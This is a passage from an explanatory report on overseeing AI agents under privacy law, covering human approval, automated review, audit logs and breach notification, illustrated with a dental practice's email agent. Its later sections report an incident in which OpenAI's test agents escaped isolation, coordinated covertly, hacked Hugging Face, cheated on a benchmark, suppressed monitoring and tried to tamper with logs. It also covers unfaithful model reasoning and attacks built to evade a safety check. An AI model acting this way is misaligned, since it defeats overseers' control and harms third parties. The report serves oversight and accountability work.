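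The largest recent test involving an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask users by default to approve many of its commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, but they were not necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. An automated check, which uses a model to review each action, judged the same commands. Anthropic's published totals imply the following breakdown:

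| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Together, the testers and the automated check would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed (13.6%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were also more likely to miss the commands that the software missed.

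Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and software commands are harder to judge than a letter addressed to the wrong patient. The figures therefore do not predict how a dental receptionist would perform. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to the receptionist too, because it fits earlier research on attention to automated systems.

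Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to the two groups and a model graded the harm.

### When approval is evidence of care

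The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor among the threats that agents create. Approval requests appeal to deployers because they seem to move responsibility to whoever approves. The AEPD judges whether supervision is effective by looking at the reviewer's authority, training, independence, diligence and resources, including information and time.

The dental group's receptionist might fail several of these tests. She can check whether a reply is going to the right Ruth, but she cannot judge whether Ruth should stop taking a drug. If the screen shows only the draft, she cannot see that the agent opened the wrong record. And if her manager expects her to clear the queue by ten o'clock, she has a reason to approve every draft.

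If she approved 200 drafts in ten minutes, she would have spent an average of three seconds on each. A claimant could use the group's records to show that nobody had read the drafts. A court might reasonably treat the approval step as worse than having none, because it gave managers a reason to leave out better safeguards.

The number of requests matters too. If the agent asked permission for each of ten steps in 200 daily tasks, somebody would have to answer 2,000 requests a day, which would take nearly three hours even at five seconds each. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a single command. The group should therefore show the receptionist the complete task on one screen: the patient's email, the record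 the agent opened, the draft and the recipient's address.

The group can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding two deliberately faulty drafts a week and blocking them from being sent. This would produce about 100 results in a year. Reviewers who missed many of the faulty drafts would need more time, better information or fewer drafts. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the exercise might also make people more careful.

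### Software that supervises software

An automated supervisor can review far more actions than a person can, without tiring. The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively and suggests that organisations may need supervisor agents. The AEPD also mentions using agents to monitor other agents.

But a supervisor built on a language model can share the agent's weaknesses. It may misread the same ambiguous email or follow the same planted instruction. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic then strengthened the check, which reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the check should miss a smaller share in ordinary use, but it can still fail.

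None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models that used the check, but this test shows little about how much the check contributed. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without additional safeguards.

Legally, a second program cannot remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, however accurate it is, because it is not a human. An automated check therefore does not satisfy the rule even when it is better than a tired reviewer, who may satisfy it less reliably than the organisation thinks. For serious decisions, it is sensible to use both, with the software screening every case and a person reviewing few enough to consider each one properly.

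The group has more freedom with emails, where Article 22 probably doesn't apply. It would be hard to call the group careless for relying on a tested recipient check instead of having a receptionist look over each email, at least for replies that reveal little. But even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Which actions most need a person

The AEPD recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and suggests asking a person before an agent uses a login from its memory in a critical step. Asking before the login was used would have given the dental group a chance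 to stop its agent from using the forgotten billing login.

Taken literally, the list would require approval for every email, including one that gives the opening hours. The group should reserve people's attention for actions that are serious, hard to undo and dependent on judgement that ordinary code cannot supply. On that basis, a person should approve:

- anything that could change a patient's treatment, with a dentist as the reviewer
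- sending clinical details, especially to somebody other than the patient
- removing a patient from the practice's list
- permanently deleting records or emailing many patients at once
- using access that the group did not grant for the task

If there were 20 important cases a day, a reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. Checking every draft would take longer and leave less time for the important ones. For the most serious decisions, the AEPD suggests that two people check separately. This is most useful if the second doesn't know what the first decided.

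A personal agent needs similar limits, but its user can set some of them. The ICO gives the example of an agent that buys things freely up to a certain price and asks permission above it. But a price limit does little to protect privacy, since the agent could still give the user's medical history to a free service. Ruth would also want her agent to ask before sharing health information with anyone new.

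Somebody must also be available to answer approval requests. If one arrives at two in the morning, the agent should wait, and the software should block the action until a person responds. But waiting can be dangerous for a patient who writes that her mouth won't stop bleeding after an extraction. The group should have a dentist write an emergency reply in advance, with the number to call and no details from the patient's record, so the agent can send it immediately without approval.

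## What to log, and how logs prove care

A receptionist's approval helps the dental group in a dispute only if the group can prove that she gave it, what was on her screen and how long she took. She is unlikely to remember one draft after approving thousands, so the group needs an audit log and has to decide before anything goes wrong what the log will record.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

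Suppose Ruth complains that the agent sent her details to someone else. An investigator would first ask where the task came from. The AEPD distinguishes between data accesses that originate in the agent's design, its configuration (including scheduled jobs) and a user's prompts. If a receptionist asked for a list of every patient on blood thinners, the group may need to train her better, but if an overnight job produced the list, the investigator should talk to whoever set it up.

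If the agent logs in to an insurer's website with the dental group's shared account, the insurer's log will contain only that account's name. The group needs its own log that matches each login to the person or email that prompted it.

The log should also identify the model that answered each request and the version of the standing instruction, so that an investigator can tell exactly which software ran. The product name is not enough, because a vendor may use a fallback model, as in Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1.

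The log should also record the data the agent retrieved, the tools it called, the checks that ran, any approval and the result. At ten steps per email and 200 emails a day, the agent would generate about 365,000 events in six months. Each event needs a task number, or nobody will be able to piece together one email's history.

The following invented entry summarises one task. A patient with the same name as Ruth has emailed to ask which medicines the practice has on file for her. Ruth is patient 11406, and the patient who emailed is patient 20871.

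| Question | Log entry for task 58213 |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 09:12:04 to 09:14:35 |
| Who gave the task? | Email 7741, from the address on file for patient 20871; standing instruction, version 14 |
| What ran? | Agent "reception-1", software version 3.2; language model version of 28 October |
| What data did it retrieve? | Searched patients by name and found 11406 and 20871; opened the medication list of 11406 |
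| Which tools did it call? | Patient search, record look-up, email |
| Which checks ran? | Filter for planted instructions: found nothing. Recipient check: switched off |
| Who approved? | Reviewer 7; screen showed only the draft; opened 09:14:31, approved 09:14:34 |
| What resulted? | Sent email 7742 to the address on file for patient 20871 |

The agent replied to the person who had asked the question, so the address alone looks correct. By comparing the patient numbers, the investigator can see that the agent opened Ruth's record but wrote to another patient with the same name. The agent had searched by name, found two patients and chosen the wrong one, although the sender's address would have identified the right one.

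The recipient check would have blocked the email because the address did not match the one in Ruth's record. The reviewer had three seconds and could not see which record the agent had opened. If the group's record of configuration changes shows that somebody switched the check off on 2 November while installing version 14 of the instruction, the evidence points mainly to the group's own settings and gives little reason to blame the receptionist.

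The group can also search the roughly 1,600 tasks since 2 November for other emails in which the patient numbers don't match. Without the log, it might have to treat everyone who wrote in that week as a possible victim.

### What the law requires

The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance but does not specify an event log. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, which lists why an organisation uses personal data, whose data it uses, who receives it and, where possible, when the organisation will delete it. The dental group's record should mention the agent and the model provider, but it would not help anyone reconstruct task 58213.

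The AEPD expects controllers to update this catalogue when an agent takes over existing work, because the agent may introduce new recipients, transfers abroad or retention periods. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt from Article 30, but the exemption does not cover health data. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* reports that the EU's data protection bodies support lighter record-keeping for smaller firms if it doesn't compromise fundamental rights.

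A controller's accountability and security duties therefore create an indirect need for detailed logs. HIPAA is more explicit, requiring a practice in Ohio to have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data.

The EU AI Act also explicitly requires logs, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its everyday operation. The Act lists minimum fields only for certain remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These fields are the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk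 systems, such as recruitment agents, must decide for themselves which fields to log.

Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both requirements apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

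When a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer may have no logs "under their control". The dental group's contract should therefore let it export the logs during an investigation and before it changes vendors.

These AI Act duties do not apply before December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them and generally exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment agent bought in 2026 could therefore be exempt from the logging rules for years, but agents change so often that it may lose the exemption.

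Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For the patient email agent, which is usually not high-risk, keeping logs for six months is only a useful benchmark.

Logs also need supporting documents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. A deployer needs a named reviewer with defined authority, a rule for when to intervene, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

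### The unfinished logging standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a standard for logging in AI systems, known in its European draft as prEN ISO/IEC 24970. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the version that went to a vote in November 2025, divides the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The operational triggers include software errors, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.

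VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations and recovery attempts among the required information. Logs should also capture times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Error details alone would not have helped Ruth, because no software failed in task 58213. The search ran, the record opened and the email arrived. The group would find the mistake only if it also logged ordinary requests and outcomes.

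According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system. The dental group could start with the fields in the sample entry and review them after each incident.

Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard was still in final draft. A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had reached public enquiry. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act's requirements. The European draft is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the vendor will probably use it more than the dental group will.

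A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a claimant could cite the drafts as evidence of what specialists consider good practice, but ignoring a draft is not in itself a breach.

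### Logs copy the data they protect

A full log is a second store of patient data that could be stolen. The AEPD warns that the people who manage logs may also breach confidentiality, and that organisations may reuse the data for other purposes, such as adjusting a language model.

Logging also reduces staff privacy. The sample entry shows how long reviewer 7 spent on a draft, and a manager could use thousands of such entries to rank the receptionists. The AEPD calls logging "hyper-surveillance" when it goes beyond what privacy and security require. The group should decide who may use these timings, and for what, before collecting them.

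Patients can also ask to see log data about themselves. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked up his data, and he asked for details. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the colleagues' own rights had to be considered.

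Ruth could therefore find out when the agent opened her record and for what purpose, but usually not which receptionist approved the email. The Court withheld names to protect people, so its ruling does not justify the group concealing that an agent was involved. A receptionist may also have a right to see the prompts she typed.

Ruth might then ask the group to delete its log entries about her. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. That exception fits an email in dispute much better than years of routine messages.

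The group can reduce the amount of personal data in its logs, but each method makes an investigation harder:

| Method | Applied to Ruth | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| References instead of content | Log the record number and the fields opened, but not the names of her medicines | The original must still exist, unchanged |
| Pseudonyms | Replace her patient number with a code and store the key elsewhere | Cannot identify her without the key |
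| Tiered access | Engineers see times and errors; the data protection officer can open the content | Has to wait for permission |
| Short retention | Delete the content after 30 days | Little to examine if she complains late |
| No content in component logs | The model provider logs only where a request came from and its type | No independent copy to compare with the group's log |

For patient records, logging references instead of copies is probably the best starting point, because the database already holds the content. But the database must keep old versions, or a correction to Ruth's medication list could hide what the agent read. References are much less useful after an attack, because if the agent followed an instruction on a web page, the attacker can change the page the next day. The group should therefore keep a restricted copy of any outside material the agent read, at least for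 a short time.

Pseudonyms reduce the damage if somebody steals the log without the key. The GDPR still applies to the log, because the group can identify the patients.

The AEPD suggests keeping content out of the logs of shared components, such as the language model, and recording it separately for each kind of processing. That would stop the model provider from accumulating everybody's data in one place. The group deploying the agent would then have only its own log to show what it sent.

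Different parts of the log can have different retention periods. If the group deleted email content after 30 days instead of six months, its log would hold the text of about 6,000 emails instead of 36,500. It could keep the patient numbers, software versions, times and checks for longer.

How long to keep logs depends on how late a problem might come to light. The intruder at South Staffordshire Water lay dormant for 20 months, so six months of logs would not have reached back to the break-in. Claimants in England usually have six years to sue for negligence, or three for personal injury. It would be hard to justify keeping the full content of health emails for that long, but keeping a pseudonymised outline might be justifiable.

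### How to tell whether somebody changed the log

The dental group would have a motive to edit task 58213 before anyone outside saw it. The AEPD recommends an "integrity-controlled record" of responsibilities, decisions, designs and operating events. A hash chain is one way to create such a record.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the program calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry also changes the hashes after it.

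In a toy version with small numbers, each log entry is a number and the starting fingerprint is 1. Each new fingerprint is the remainder when 7 times the previous fingerprint, plus the new entry, is divided by 101. The first entry, 12, gives 1 × 7 + 12 = 19, so the fingerprint is 19. The second, 45, gives 19 × 7 + 45 = 178, so the fingerprint is 178 − 101 = 77.

Now suppose somebody changes the second entry from 45 (Ruth's record) to 52 (her namesake's):

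| Event | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Altered entry | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 12 | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| Record opened | 45 | 77 | 52 | 84 |
| Email sent | 30 | 64 | 30 | 12 |

The last fingerprint is now 12 instead of 64, even though the last entry didn't change. With this toy rule, someone tampering with the log could easily find other entries that bring the fingerprint back to 64, but real hash functions make that practically impossible.

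Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The group should therefore send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. If the outsider received 64 on Tuesday evening, the group could not later present a log whose last fingerprint is 12 as the original. The outsider learns nothing about Ruth from the fingerprint.

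A hash chain can expose later changes but cannot prove that the original entries were true or complete. An agent that writes its own log might leave something out, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. It is safer to have the patient database and the email system record the agent's requests, and to give the agent no way to edit those entries.

The chain also has to allow for deletion. If the group builds it from hashes of the content, it can delete the content and keep the chain intact. But someone could recover a short deleted entry, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible date until one matched. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the group deletes that value along with the content.

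Since 2017, American federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of digital data is genuine, typically by comparing hashes, instead of testifying in court.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The sample entry does not show why the agent opened Ruth's record rather than her namesake's. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator may too readily accept this text as a true account of the agent's reasons.

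Researchers at Anthropic tested how reliable models' written reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

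Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a model's written reasoning is still generated text, and it can leave out whatever determined the result. Some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning.

The reasoning can still give an investigator a lead. If it contains the words "two patients match, so I will use the first", the investigator can test whether the order of the search results caused the mistake. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, so that an organisation can repeat a decision.

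The group could recreate task 58213 with invented patients and run it 100 times, then another 100 times with the order of the two names reversed. If the agent nearly always opened whichever record came first, that would be much better evidence of the cause than anything the model wrote. It would also suggest that ordinary testing could have found the fault.

The method works only while the old model is available. If a vendor withdraws a version after three months, a later investigation may be impossible, so the contract should set how long the group can rerun that version.

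### Agent identifiers and outside audits

The dental group's log covers only its own side of a transaction. If its agent contacts an insurer, the insurer may not know that it is dealing with an agent, or whose. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers identifiers that would tell other parties that an agent is involved and could link to information about it. If both logs recorded the identifier and a task number, an investigator could match the insurer's entry to the group's.

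An identifier needs protection against forgery. The AEPD suggests checking agents' identities cryptographically and having agents verify each other before they exchange data. A genuine identifier shows only where an agent came from, not whether it behaved properly. Criminals also have little reason to label their agents.

A permanent identifier would create a new privacy problem, particularly for personal agents. If Ruth's agent gave the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site, those businesses could combine what they knew about her. The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for outside services to prevent this kind of profiling. The agent's provider could keep a protected list that matches the tokens to users, so an investigator with legal authority could still trace a harmful act.

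Outside audits address the risk that a deployer never examines its own logs critically. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes between audits by the organisation itself, by an interested party such as a customer, and by an independent body. The dental group could use its contractual rights to audit the vendor, but would probably learn more from an independent audit that many practices paid for together.

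The AEPD argues that supervision should be at least as automated as the work it covers. Software could compare the patient numbers in all of the group's 73,000 emails a year. A human auditor could check a random sample for disclosures that no simple rule would catch, such as a reply that mentions Ruth's sister.

The European Parliament and Council have begun to provide for outside assessment of agents by amending the AI Act. The amendments list technologies that outside bodies can seek official approval to assess, and one category includes "Agentic AI". But providers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, can assess their own systems, so outside bodies may assess few such agents.

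An audit report protects a deployer only for what the audit covered, as Australian Clinical Labs found after relying on an outside firm's limited investigation. For example, a September audit of the agent would be poor evidence about a recipient check that somebody switched off in November.

### Logs as evidence

Logs are especially useful to a controller under the GDPR, which has to prove that its security was appropriate in practice. The dental group's log could show that the recipient check ran on every email and which emails it blocked. If the group has to pay compensation for a loss that a vendor or model provider caused, logs can also help it recover part of the money from that company.

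The other side can also use these records to prove its case, as happened with Capita's own alerts and test reports. If the dental group's log had flagged 12 mismatched emails before Ruth's, the group could hardly argue that the mismatch in hers was unforeseeable. Organisations that keep logs are therefore under some pressure to read them.

Logging very little is risky for an American deployer, even though the claimant normally has to prove negligence. A medical practice could breach HIPAA by keeping so few logs, and a court might shift the burden of proof to the deployer, as one did to the defendants in the drowning case *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*. A deployer without logs would also struggle to show that an outsider or its vendor was to blame.

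Destroying logs is even more dangerous. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that should expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information. If information is lost because the party failed to do so, and it can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair any harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party.

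Routine deletion after 30 days would therefore usually be innocent before Ruth complained. On the day she complains, the group should suspend deletion of records of the relevant tasks, including the configuration changes and any similar emails. It should also ask the vendor and the model provider to do the same, because their copies may expire first.

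## Detecting, stopping and reporting an agent's failures

The dental group's log can show when the agent sent Ruth's medication list to her namesake. But if nobody reads the log until Ruth complains, the agent may go on confusing patients for weeks. The AEPD advises organisations to assume that failures will happen. The group therefore needs to decide in advance how it will notice a failure, who can stop the agent, and whom the group must tell.

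### How long a fault lasts

The damage depends on how fast the agent works and how long it carries on:

records affected = records per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

Capita's systems raised an alert on the day of the break-in, but the company took another 58 hours to isolate the infected device, so better detection would have helped very little.

Software can respond much sooner. Over an eight-hour day, the dental agent opens about 25 records an hour, one for each email. A hijacked agent that opened one record a second could open all 40,000 in about 11 hours, between closing time and the next morning. If the group's software halted the agent when it opened a fiftieth record within an hour, it would stop the hijacked agent in less than a minute. At the earlier figure of $150 of harm per patient, the loss would be at most $7,500 instead of $6 million.

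The limit would rarely stop an agent that was working properly. If emails arrived independently, about seven in every million working hours would have 50 or more. In practice, emails bunch together on Monday mornings, so the group should check the limit against its own busiest hours.

A thief could still stay under the limit by stealing 40 records an hour while the practice was closed, and would have them all in about nine weeks. The group therefore also needs a check that compares each record with the sender of the email, and a single mismatch should stop that task. A single attempt to use a login the group never issued to the agent should also stop the task, since no such attempt is innocent.

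When the dental agent stops, receptionists answer the emails, so a false alarm does little harm and the group has no good reason to wait until it is certain of a failure before stopping the agent. But if the agent stops too easily, an attacker could shut the service down by sending hostile emails. It would be sensible to suspend one sender's task first, and the whole agent only if the problem spreads.

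The agent also has to be unable to interfere with its monitor. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The group should run its monitor from a separate account and treat unexpected silence from the monitor as an alarm.

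### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Closing the program may not stop everything it has started. Queued emails may still go out, an overnight job may start a new copy, and anyone who copied the agent's tokens, including any refresh tokens like those the Drift thief took, may still be able to use them. The group therefore needs a list of every credential the agent holds and a way to revoke them all at once, and should test this before an incident.

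It should save the logs and the agent's memory before cleaning anything up, or it may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Some repairs can cause further damage. If the group restored yesterday's diary, it would also delete the appointments that patients and receptionists had made since. A record of who made each change would let the group reverse only the agent's changes. The group cannot undo a disclosure made by email, but it can ask the recipient to delete the email and confirm this in writing, which may affect whether the group has to report the disclosure.

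### When an agent's mistake is a notifiable breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that causes the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without authority, whether by accident or through an unlawful act. The group would have a weak argument if it claimed that its security never failed because the agent used only the access it had. The definition covers accidents, and European regulators' guidance treats a letter or email sent to the wrong person as a breach. The same reasoning applies when an agent, rather than a receptionist, chooses the address.

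Still, some infringements of the GDPR are not breaches in this sense. The results below are likely, but the facts could change any of them.

| What the agent did | Personal data breach? | Tell the regulator? | Tell the patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed Ruth's medication list to her namesake | Yes, accidental disclosure | Probably | Yes, if the list reveals something serious |
| Used the forgotten billing login to find private patients | Probably, unauthorised access | Perhaps not, if the data stayed inside the group | Probably not |
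| Deleted Thursday's diary, with no copy | Yes, accidental loss | Yes, if patients could miss treatment they need | Yes, if the treatment is urgent |
| Recorded a penicillin allergy for the wrong patient | Arguably, accidental alteration | Yes, if a dentist could have relied on it | Yes, if it could have affected treatment |
| Opened Ruth's whole record to answer a question about parking | Usually not, but it breaks the minimisation rule | No | No |

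Article 33 requires the controller to notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34 the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. It need not tell them if, for example, encryption makes the data unreadable or the controller has since taken steps that remove the high risk. The UK GDPR has the same rules.

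Regulators consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. If the monitor flagged Ruth's email at 09:20 and a manager confirmed the mistake at 11:00, the group would have until 11:00 on Friday to report the breach. It could report the facts it had by then and supply the rest in stages.

A group that never checks for failures would become aware of them much later, but it would gain little from the delay, because the regulator could treat the inability to notice a misdirected email as a security failure in itself.

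If the vendor discovers the fault, it must tell the group without undue delay. Regulators generally count the group's 72 hours from that message, so a slow vendor would not make the group late. But the agent might be emailing strangers during the delay, so the contract should set a deadline in hours for the vendor's warning.

The group must document every breach, including those it does not report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. That would spare practices some paperwork over minor mistakes. But if a popular agent were mixing up people with the same name in hundreds of practices, and each practice saw only one or two cases, regulators would find it harder to notice.

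### Notification in the United States

Every American state has a breach notification law, but most cover only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank details. Many also cover medical information. Some require notice when an outsider gains access to the data, others only when someone acquires it or when fraud is likely. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to tell the people affected within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also inform the attorney general within 15 days of telling those residents.

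Ohio's law exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, so the Ohio practice would follow HIPAA's notification rule for patient data. HIPAA does not cover employment records, so if an agent leaked the practice's payroll file, the practice might not have to report the leak under either law.

HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the practice can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The practice has to consider how sensitive the data was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and how far the practice has reduced the risk. A written promise from Ruth's namesake to delete the email would help. If the practice can't rebut the presumption, it must tell Ruth without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It can report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to the federal government once a year, but must report larger ones within the same 60 days.

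The 60 days start when the practice discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. So under HIPAA, unlike under the GDPR, weak monitoring can make a notice late even if the practice sends it the day it learns of the breach.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and was relying on isolated test computers to contain them.

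OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe signs of trouble going back to May. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and replied, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the same service to reach the internet.

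| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
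| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the service's developer |
| 7 July | The service was running again with new restrictions | Tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet within about a day |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is probably the hardest for OpenAI to defend, because the monitoring had worked and the responders had correctly identified the cause. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

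California alleges that events outside the company should also have warned OpenAI in May and June, but no court has tested the allegation. According to Stief (2026), in *Autonome KI vor Gericht*, the complaint says that agents made about 17,000 edits to a German wiki to exchange ways around their restrictions. It also lists a flood of uploads to the public software library RubyGems, partial outages at Wikimedia that the agents presumably caused, and non-public data they obtained from Australian government bodies.

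### The July intrusion and its discovery

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. On 10 July, one of them found and shared 14 working Hugging Face logins left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized".

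*OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) gives the complaint's figures: roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack, 17,600 hostile actions, and two weeks of full-time repair work for Hugging Face's security team.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

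The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that investigators linked it to the attack the next day by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came six days after the main intrusion had ended. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

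Stopping the agents completely took even longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. A company can't reliably switch off agents without a complete list of where they are running.

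### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. It adds that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

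They found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. The agents then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering is a good reason for a deployer to keep its log where the agent cannot write to it.

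But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigation is valuable evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care, since that depends largely on the warnings in May and June and on the delay until 19 July.

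### Incidents known and incidents disclosed

In August OpenAI described the events in its technical report as "an outlier scenario". According to the complaint, the company has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only about a third of these incidents public, 27 by Stief's account and 28 according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

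Some of the incidents allegedly involved personal data. The complaint refers to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that agents gained access to personally identifiable information in some cases. Stief writes that OpenAI quietly notified dozens of organisations, including universities and law enforcement bodies, and that personal data had been exposed at some of them. OpenAI has said that the July events did not affect its customers' data, but this does not address the allegation about other people's data.

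Keeping these incidents quiet did not necessarily break a notification law, because such laws generally require the organisation that holds people's data to tell them, even if somebody else's agent broke in. If OpenAI told a university privately, the university then had to work out whom to notify, which would have required enough detail from OpenAI.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026. The group relies on California's data access and fraud statutes and on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction against unauthorised computer access and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm.

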